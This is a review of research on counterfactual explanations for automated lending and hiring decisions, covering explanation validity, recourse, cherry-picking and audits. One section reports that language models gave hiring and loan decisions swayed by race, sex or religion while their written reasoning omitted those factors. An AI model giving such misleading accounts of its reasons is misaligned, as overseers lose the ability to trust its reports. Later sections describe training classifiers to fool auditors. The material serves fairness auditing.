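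A program can avoid relying on the model's knowledge of itself by rerunning the classifier on each edit and asking the model for another. This is closer to the search methods used for other classifiers. *iFlip* (2026) works this way, and gives the language model feedback on the classifier's confidence and on which words matter most. It achieved a better balance between success and small edits than three earlier methods.

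### Influences missing from the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might read it to check for bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Some of these decisions may have flipped by chance, but chance does not explain why the model selected black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often.

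*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. Like UNMASK, which looked for spurious features in text classifiers, its program uses a language model to suggest features that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one emphasising the feature and one removing it, and applies McNemar's test to the decisions. It reports a feature if the effect is significant and the model being tested cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

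Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from refusal to approval. In its reasoning, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem when it refused the loan and as acceptable when it approved it. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision flipped.

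The program also found influences that earlier audits had not looked for. Two Gemma models' loan approval rates were 3 to 5 points higher when the application was in a formal tone or indicated good English. All the unmentioned effects of sex favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases, partly because it discussed race and sex openly. It mentioned one racial feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

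To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features. The program found 85% of the biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded every bias that the model stated openly. As with UNMASK, the program can test only features that a language model suggests, and a person still has to decide whether each influence is legitimate.

Written explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They showed other language models one tested model's answer to a case and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. Removing 30%, for example, would raise accuracy from 70% to 79%. A model's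 own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Such failures also involved attributes other than sex and race. When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations were more often misleading if the person's education or occupation changed, while changes of sex, race or age made little difference.

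## Why can a correct counterfactual still mislead?

People use the explanation of one decision to predict others, and even an accurate counterfactual can lead them to the wrong prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and explains that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

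The bank's statement covers only one record, that of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. But her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that $14,000 will still be enough when she is two years older and earns more. She may also suppose that people in a similar position need about the same increase, and pass the advice on to a colleague. Readers can make other assumptions too. In a study for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important ones for the original prediction.

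### Three false inferences from a true statement

Suppose the bank's model accepts everyone who earns at least $60,000. It also accepts people who earn between $48,000 and $60,000, but only if they are under 34 and have a balance between $13,500 and $18,000. A model can learn such an odd rule if a few people who met those conditions happened to repay their loans.

| | Age | Income | Balance | Decision |
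|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today | 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refused |
| The counterfactual | 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Accepted |
| She saves more than the bank suggested | 32 | $50,000 | $19,000 | Refused |
| She carries out her plan | 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refused |
| A colleague also adds $10,000 | 33 | $47,000 | $14,000 | Refused |

The bank's statement is true, and all three inferences are false.

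Günther and colleagues define the property that each inference needs. A set of accepted records that includes the counterfactual is monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature by any amount never takes the score of a record in the set below the acceptance threshold. In the example, this is true of income but not of the balance, because the model refuses the applicant if her balance rises above $18,000.

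The counterfactual x_C is stable if it lies inside a box (a range for each feature) where f(x) ≥ t everywhere. Here the box covers ages under 34, incomes above $48,000 and balances between $13,500 and $18,000.

It is stable around the input if x₀ lies inside a box where every record x satisfies

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

The bank refuses everyone in the box today but would accept them all after the same change. In the example, the box contains people under 34 with incomes between $48,000 and $60,000 and balances between $3,500 and $8,000. The colleague earns too little to be in it.

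This counterfactual has both kinds of stability, but the applicant's plan still fails because she leaves the box on her 34th birthday. The definitions allow a box of any size, but its width determines whether it helps her. Günther and colleagues give an example of a narrow margin in a random forest, a common classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained one with 20 trees to predict income from survey data. A person who worked slightly more hours than the counterfactual prescribed would lose the favourable prediction.

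Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that counterfactuals are only meant to describe the model. That is a good defence of "with $14,000 you would have got the loan", but not of "save $14,000 and you will get the loan when you reapply", which is a prediction about a different record at a later date. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to show people what to change, so a lender who uses them for that purpose has to check more than one record.

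Some changes work whatever the other features are. In the example, an income of $60,000 gets the applicant accepted at any age and with any balance. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call such a change strongly valid. They call a change weakly valid if it works when the person's other features stay as they are. They prove that no method can always find a strongly valid change. For instance, a lender might accept only people who have either a mortgage or a car loan, but not both. For someone with neither, taking out one works only if they don't also have the other, so neither change is strongly valid. Nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity.

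### How little one record reveals

In an earlier paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the same group and others (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examined what anyone can deduce with certainty from an explanation of one decision. Their analysis starts with all the scoring functions that the bank might be using, such as all continuous ones. Learning the applicant's own score rules out the functions that would have given her a different one. Learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if this second step can narrow down the scores that a random sample of other people might receive.

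If a classifier can be any continuous function, an ordinary counterfactual about one applicant doesn't limit how it scores other people. Suppose it refuses her at $4,000 and would accept her at $14,000. Whatever scores we choose for 1,000 other applicants, some continuous function produces those scores and both of her outcomes, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. The same argument works for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can treat every person separately. It also works for any finite number of counterfactuals, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

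The conclusion changes if the reader knows the function is simple. Suppose the score at $14,000 is 0.52, the threshold is 0.50, and the bank guarantees that a $1,000 change never moves the score by more than 0.02. Then every balance from $13,000 to $15,000 succeeds if nothing else changes. A guarantee that no closer record succeeds is also informative, because it means the bank would refuse everyone nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual record. But practical search programs rarely provide this guarantee. The nearest successful record also lies at the decision boundary, so an applicant who falls slightly short of it could still be refused.

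This result shows that, without further information, the applicant cannot be certain that her inferences are right. It does not show that they are usually wrong, and it allows for functions that no bank would obtain by training on real data. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work, and they accept that such explanations can be useful for finding bugs. A developer who follows a false lead loses an afternoon, far less than the two years the loan applicant could lose.

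### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues (2026) propose that the lender, who can examine the model, state which inferences are safe on what they call an explanation card. Their main example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the time of the Deutschmark. The lender refuses an applicant who has no savings and advises opening a savings account with 100 DM. According to the card, this advice remains valid with any larger amount, provided that the applicant does not also open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The same advice would work for similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

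With a decision tree, the boxes are easy to compute. Each branch on the path to a decision sets a limit on one feature, such as "savings above 100 DM", and together these limits form the box around the counterfactual. To find the box around the applicant, a program shifts the first box back by the recommended change and keeps only the part where the tree's output is a refusal.

These limits can be too cautious, because a neighbouring branch may lead to the same decision. A second card, for a tree that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. Its guarantee applies only to people whose education doesn't go beyond a master's, although someone with a doctorate might also get the favourable prediction.

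Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative, because other people may fall inside the box. Monotonicity in one feature is not enough, because it covers only records that match the counterfactual exactly in every other feature. If those features vary continuously, the probability that a random person's record matches is zero.

A card can't fix a bad explanation, so if the box is tiny, it can only show the applicant that the advice is fragile. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. Altmeyer and colleagues instead change the model, by using counterfactuals in training. Their method can make a classifier less sensitive to features that people can't change, such as age. With those features held fixed, it reduced the size of the change needed for a favourable prediction by 19% on average.

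### Changing jobs to get a loan

Even if the lender describes the model perfectly, the applicant still has to act on the advice in the real world. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people easily overlook:

1. Each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.
2. The training data are enough to show how changes in different features compare.
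3. The advice can ignore the rest of the person's life.
4. The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in only one direction, and has only two outcomes.

Their main example concerns a lender who considers income and length of employment. Suppose the lender adds income in thousands of dollars to five points for each year in the current job, and approves applicants who score at least 65. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 60. The lender tells her, correctly, that it would have approved her if she had earned another $5,000.

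| | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $45,000 | 3 | 60 | Refused |
| The counterfactual | $50,000 | 3 | 65 | Accepted |
| She moves to a better-paid job | $52,000 | 0 | 52 | Refused |
| She waits six months for a small raise | $47,500 | 3.5 | 65 | Accepted |

If the loan applicant changes jobs, she earns more than the lender asked for but ends up further from approval than when she started, because her length of employment resets. The explanation did not mention length of employment, so she had no reason to protect it. A new job would have to pay $65,000 for the salary alone to be enough. If she stays in her current job, half the recommended raise is enough, because her length of employment grows while she waits.

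Which feature an explanation mentions also depends on the training data, because most methods use that data to scale the features. Scaling might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income for one lender and $10,000 for another, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. The lender also doesn't know what else she wants. If she plans to change jobs for better health insurance, following advice to stay where she is would mean giving up that insurance, which the model doesn't take into account.

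As for the fourth assumption, Barocas and colleagues point out that a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed five or more. They also note that lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend. An applicant who wants a cheap loan may follow a counterfactual that leads only to an expensive one.

A common reply is to offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. This helps because she knows which changes are easy for her and fit her other plans. But each option still describes one record with everything else held fixed, so "earn $5,000 more" would still appear without a warning about changing jobs. Each extra option also reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret. The lender could instead tailor the advice by collecting details of her health, family and career plans, but Barocas and colleagues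 consider that a serious threat to her privacy.

### Advice that includes the side effects

The job example goes wrong because one action changes two features. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice therefore needs a causal model, as counterfactual fairness does. In their example, a lender accepts an applicant if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. He needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank, with the other feature held fixed.

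Now suppose that people in his position save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. For this applicant, U is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. If U stays the same, each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the balance, and therefore 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total. He is $25,000 short, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

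| | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Counterfactual on salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Counterfactual on balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| A raise, including its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The counterfactual on salary specified two and a half times as much as he needed. Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual shows a better yield at a higher altitude. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of height, the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that altering only the features that a counterfactual changes is guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if those features do not affect any others.

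Their alternative is to search for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest record, and to calculate each action's side effects before checking the classifier's decision. In their test on the German credit data, the ordinary counterfactual for one 32-year-old man was to be six years older. The causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period by two months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort.

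How much effort this saves depends on the causal model and the measure of effort. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which and estimated the size of the effects by linear regression. If an assumed effect does not exist, the recommended change will be too small. In the salary example, an applicant who spends the whole raise will reach only $210,000 and be refused again. The counterfactual of $100,000 is higher than most people need, but it doesn't depend on their saving habits.

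Karimi and colleagues also suggest calling ordinary counterfactuals "contrastive" explanations, since they only compare two records. The new name would make this limit clearer, but it would not improve the advice the applicant gets.

### When the lender retrains the model

Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice that was correct in January may no longer work in December. An edit that barely crosses the decision boundary is especially likely to stop working. If the minimum balance for approval rises from $13,500 to $15,000, an applicant who saved $14,000 will be rejected.

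Robust counterfactuals add a safety margin. For example, the lender might recommend $16,000, which would still work after this change but cost the applicant $2,000 more. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for edits that work across the many models that fit the training data almost as well as the lender's own. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other methods, which offer either a set of options with a guaranteed probability of remaining valid or a whole region of successful records.

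All such guarantees depend on which model changes the method allows for. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, under eight kinds of change. The methods' ranking varied with the kind of change. A guarantee against small adjustments to a network's weights was weak evidence that the advice would still work after retraining. A method can also seem more robust than it is if it finds answers for few people or recommends very large changes.

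The advice itself may cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree improves people's skills, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of skill, and software can fake it. If many refused applicants follow advice to increase their activity, it will no longer indicate skill, and the retrained model will ignore it. The dummy credit cards described earlier pose the same problem, except that here the company recommended the trick.

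König and colleagues simulated this in several settings, including one based on college admissions data. They retrained each model on a mix of the original applicants and people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of those who had followed ordinary counterfactuals by nearly 80%. When the advice was limited to causes of the true outcome, acceptance rates did not change in any setting. The fall was so large partly because König and colleagues made effects easier to change than causes, so that ordinary counterfactuals would recommend changing effects.

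Limiting advice to causes can also fail. In another of their examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, so the model accepts them. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If these people get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified, because most lack the independence that the job also requires. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 are from the original population and 200 got a degree after being rejected. Of the 600 people with a degree, about 220 + 36 = 256 are qualified. This is only 43%, so the retrained model rejects all 600, including the 400 who had degrees from the start.

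Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law could treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended change, the lender would have to grant the loan, even if the model had since changed. This would protect the applicant without anyone having to predict the next model. The lender would bear the cost of bad advice, so it would have a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

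## Can counterfactual explanations hide a biased model?

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to study how a lender can choose among true explanations, and whether an auditor could notice. A lender refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the lender's model would also have accepted her the first time if her record had listed her as male. The lender knew that both explanations were true and claimed to prefer those with fewer changes, but it reported the longer one to avoid revealing that the decision depended on gender.

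Their definition of cherry-picking starts with all the explanations that the lender's models and search methods can produce for one applicant. A criterion, with a rule for ties, ranks these explanations. A lender cherry-picks if it reports any explanation except the top one in the true ranking, which may differ from the ranking the lender discloses.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

In a second example, five different edits would get a 30-year-old woman her loan. The last two columns rank them in two ways.

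| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| Edit 1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Edit 2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Edit 3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Edit 4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Edit 5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

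A lender that ranks edits by the number of changed features should report edit 1, which changes the applicant's gender. To avoid that, it can say that it ranks edits by Euclidean distance and report edit 3. For this distance, the lender rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the six records and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance is then √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for edit 3, slightly less than the √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for edit 1. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who hears only about Euclidean distance has no reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

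The lender can even change which edit ranks first without changing the criterion. If edit 4 had an income of €50,000, the income scale would widen, and edit 1 would have the smaller distance (1.007 against 1.021).

### Choosing the method

Switching between counterfactual methods gives someone more control over which features an explanation mentions. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten methods on 40 datasets with two kinds of classifier. For each prediction, they checked which features someone could keep out of the explanation by picking a convenient method. On average, this was possible for 99.6% of the features, taken one at a time. Getting a chosen feature into the explanation was possible for about 62%.

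In one example, a classifier predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. Two methods changed her sex to male, and one of them produced a never-married man who was also a wife. DiCE, which can draw new feature values at random, changed only her age and capital gains. Another method changed only her capital gains.

The 99.6% figure overstates how easy it is to hide a bias, because short explanations omit most features anyway. One of the ten methods changed only about 15% of the features on average. But a lender can still conceal its use of sex if any method it tries finds a successful edit that leaves sex unchanged.

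The lender may not need a second method. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that DiCE's user can choose which features it may change, and if sex and race are left out, no explanation will mention them. An honest lender also has a good reason to leave them out, since nobody can act on advice to change race. The setting alone doesn't show whether the lender is trying to hide bias.

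Goethals and colleagues also describe a lender whose model is fair but whose explanations are not. The lender tells its preferred applicants to ask for a slightly smaller loan and tells the others to double their income. An auditor who tested only the model would not detect this.

### Auditing with the lender's own code

Hinns and colleagues tested an audit of a classifier that predicts income, using US census records from the Adult dataset. The explanation provider ran DiCE with ten random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), producing up to ten different explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the seeds and a stated criterion.

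When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor found that some of the reported explanations were not the nearest. When the provider claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. Counting features produces many ties, so the provider could usually find a harmless explanation that was just as short. If 8% is the typical rate, an audit of ten cases has a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies, and an audit needs 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

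The auditor could find even those eight discrepancies only because the provider had disclosed all ten seeds. If the provider had instead tried many seeds and disclosed only those with convenient results, the auditor would have reproduced every explanation exactly. Rerunning the code shows that the stated procedure can produce an explanation, but not that the provider tried nothing else.

An auditor may not be able to tell that explanations were made to avoid sensitive features from the number of features they change. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. The two runs in a pair used the same seeds, but only one could change sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. This can happen because DiCE's random search stops at the first edit that works, and with fewer features to choose from, it sometimes finds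 a short edit sooner. Over many runs, the restriction tended to make explanations longer, but a provider reports only one run, and its average could easily be due to the seed.

### Auditing with the explanations alone

Refused applicants or journalists might collect many explanations from one lender without learning anything about its model or method. Hinns and colleagues prove that outsiders cannot detect cherry-picking if the lender could be using any model and any method. This is because every explanation is consistent with some honest procedure, and outsiders cannot show that a better explanation existed.

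Bias is easier to detect if the lender claims to use a simple model, such as a linear scorecard, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature. Suppose the lender tells a refused woman that she needs an income above 50,000, and a refused man that he needs one below 50,000. In a linear scorecard, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so the two explanations cannot both come from the model the lender described. But this check catches only lenders whose explanations contradict their claims, so a biased lender that tells every applicant to earn more would pass.

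### Training a model to look fair

A dishonest owner can also alter the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that would mislead an auditor who compares how much refused members of two groups must change to be accepted. The required changes look similar for both groups, although one group could be accepted with much smaller changes.

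The trick exploits the local minima that can trap a step-by-step search. Slack and colleagues trained each network so that a search from a person's real record ends at a distant edit, while a search from a slightly shifted record finds a much nearer one. The model's owner applies the shift only to the favoured group's records before generating advice. In one illustration, the shift raises or lowers a man's age by half a year. The auditor, who doesn't know about the shift, searches from the real records and sees no difference between the groups.

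The main test used data on American communities. The classifier predicted whether a community had violent crime, and "low risk" was the favourable result. The table gives the average distance, after rescaling, from an unfavourable prediction to a favourable one.

| Search method | Mostly black communities | Other communities | Other communities, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
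| Wachter and colleagues, adapted to change fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes (steers towards typical records) | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The shift made the favoured group's route 20 times shorter with the method of Wachter and colleagues, and 2.3 to 4.5 times shorter with the others. Without the shift, the auditor would see a sizeable gap only with DiCE. The manipulated networks were right 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 81% for an ordinary one, so an auditor would be unlikely to detect them from their accuracy. The effect was weaker on German credit records, where the search could change 7 features instead of 99.

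All four methods improve an edit step by step, so they can get stuck in local minima. The What-If Tool's search instead compares a record with every other record in a dataset, so this trick should not work on it. Slack and colleagues tested only neural networks and left open whether simpler models are vulnerable.

They also tried some defences. When the search by Wachter and colleagues started from a copy of the record with random changes, the favoured group's advantage fell from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated network's accuracy dropped to 75%. Starting from a random record left a fourfold advantage. A network with a quarter of the parameters was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy was only 72%.

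The same four researchers describe a cruder deception in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). LIME, a method for scoring the importance of features, tests a model on artificial variations of a record. Many of these look unlike real data, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a model that judged real defendants by race alone but used a harmless feature for artificial records. LIME then attributed the model's decisions to the harmless feature. A model could evade a sensitivity test in the same way if the edited records looked artificial, which is another reason to make edits realistic.

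### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the lender's choices beforehand is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. They want each industry to agree on a standard that sets the ranking criterion, the search method, the kinds of model and the features that may change. The standard should also state how many steps the search may take, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set such rules, after consulting the people affected, and to require independent audits.

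A fixed procedure prevents a lender from choosing its criterion after seeing the results. But if the procedure excludes sex and race because nobody can act on them, it will hide discrimination at every lender that follows it. Publishing the search method also helps a dishonest owner train a model to fool it. The manipulation by Slack and colleagues depends on knowing which method the auditor will use, and they did not test whether a network trained to fool one method also fools others. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible for lenders to follow a public procedure and for auditors to keep some tests private.

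Random seeds need a similar rule. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring seeds in advance or combining results over several seeds. If the lender chooses the seeds, it can try hundreds before declaring any. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the seeds after the lender has submitted its model, but that still would not show whether the lender uses the submitted model for its customers.

### Exhaustive search on simple models

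For a short decision tree, or a scorecard with a few features, a program can check every possible edit to the input. The result doesn't depend on a random seed, and the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. If changing the recorded sex would flip a decision, the full list of successful edits will include that change.

Someone still has to decide which edits on the list to report. Huang and Grote point out that the number of combinations to check for discrimination grows exponentially with the number of prohibited features. Three features give 7 combinations, and ten give 1,023. A program can check all 1,023, but an applicant cannot read them all. Editing the recorded race also misses discrimination through a proxy such as a postcode. And when a simple model is less accurate, it gives more people wrong decisions.

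### Letting the auditor query the model

The detection problem that Hinns and colleagues describe matters most to people who cannot run the model. An auditor who can submit records can resubmit Alice's application with only the gender changed and see whether the decision flips, without knowing how the lender chose her explanation. The auditor can then do the same for every applicant, and compare error rates between groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access is the minimum for an informative audit. These tests also don't require knowledge of the model's design, so the auditor can keep using them when the developer changes it.

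An auditor who can only query a model learns only about what they think to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) recommends also giving auditors access to the model's internal workings, and to its code, training data and documentation, which can suggest what to test. Comparing error rates also requires detailed records of individuals. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that anonymising the records or removing details from them could make comparisons between groups unreliable.

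Applicants could run some queries themselves, as Huang and Grote propose. The lender would have to limit how many, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Applicants may not know which edits to try, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge. Paying for case workers would make counterfactual explanations far more expensive than they are usually thought to be.

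The company can also switch models after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much bias this could add if the new model gives the same answer in every case the auditor checked. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the audited model accepts half of each. To favour one group as much as possible, the company would accept the 500 people it had refused in that group and refuse the 500 it had accepted in the other, changing 1,000 decisions. An audit of 200 cases can block at most 200 of those changes, so the gap in acceptance rates could still grow from zero to 80 percentage points. This worst case assumes the new model is flexible enough to change any unchecked decision. A larger audit narrows the possible gap, but to rule it out the auditor would have to check all 1,000 decisions the company might want to change.

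## Do counterfactual explanations help the people who receive them, and does the law require them?

People who design counterfactual methods seldom test whether their explanations help the people who receive them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

Many user studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system. Others ask people to predict the model's decisions in new cases, which tests whether they have learned how it behaves. A few check whether people notice that a model is wrong or unfair. A refused applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to predict the model's decisions, and one who wants to contest the decision needs to notice what is wrong with it. Being satisfied with an explanation helps with neither,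 and it may do harm if it leads someone to accept a bad decision.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues invented an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and asked 127 people to predict its decisions. For each of 40 cases, participants guessed the app's decision and then saw it. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another group saw a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A control group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted 40 more cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives accuracy over all 80 cases and the total ratings for satisfaction and trust.

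| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People clearly preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, but the difference in accuracy between the groups given each type could easily be due to chance. Counterfactual explanations improved predictions by about four correct answers in 80 compared with no explanation.

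With practice, participants got better at predicting the effect of a person's sex or a full stomach, but not the effect of weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This was true whichever explanation they saw. Counterfactuals about loans usually concern amounts such as income, so they may be harder to learn from.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) tested 177 people. About half used the same app, and the rest used one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Participants again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. Their predictions were right in 66% of cases about alcohol and 56% of cases about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. Familiarity with the subject affected accuracy more than the form of the explanation did.

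In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals made more correct decisions overall. Their accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points lower when it was not. They were more willing to go ahead in both cases, and driving while over the limit is a worse mistake than taking a taxi unnecessarily.

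Other experiments have also found that satisfaction and trust don't always rise with understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes two of them. In one, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but not the accuracy of people's predictions. In the other, they improved predictions without reliably increasing trust. A developer who wants to know whether people understand a model therefore has to test their predictions, because their ratings are a poor guide.

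### Edited X-rays

The largest benefit in these experiments came from counterfactual images. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 people, few of whom had experience of health care, to predict whether a classifier would label each of 12 chest X-rays as pneumonia. The classifier was wrong about half of them. One group could move a slider to turn the X-ray into a counterfactual version with cloudier or clearer lungs. The other two groups saw heatmaps made with either LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to individual pixels.

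The counterfactual group's predictions were better by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect, and their satisfaction was higher by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

The design probably exaggerates the difference in predictions. Participants could see the counterfactual while they made each prediction, and the edit nearly always changed the classifier's label. If the slider made the lungs clearer, the classifier had almost certainly predicted pneumonia, so a participant could work out the answer without understanding anything else about the classifier. But a heatmap may highlight the same part of the lungs whichever label the classifier gives.

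The descriptions participants wrote afterwards of how the classifier worked are better evidence of understanding. The counterfactual group was more likely to mention the cloudiness of the lungs, while the heatmap groups often named organs or regions that had little to do with it. Mertes and colleagues also found that the LIME group trusted the system about as much as the counterfactual group did, even though it was much worse at predicting the system's decisions. Every group received explanations, so the study doesn't show whether heatmaps were better than no explanation.

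### Ranges instead of single values

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals with ones that give a range for each feature. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Each person received either no explanation, feature-importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges.

When participants could see the model's estimate and the explanation, only those given ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the control group. They were also more willing to let the model decide, which was sensible here because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But when participants had to predict the model's estimate for new houses, no group did better than any other.

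Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but they found no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation. The difference between the single counterfactual and the control group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), which is not strong evidence that the single counterfactual is useless. The result modestly supports explanation cards, which also tell people how far a feature can vary before the advice stops working.

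### Noticing that a model is unfair

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam, the American qualifying exam for lawyers, and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

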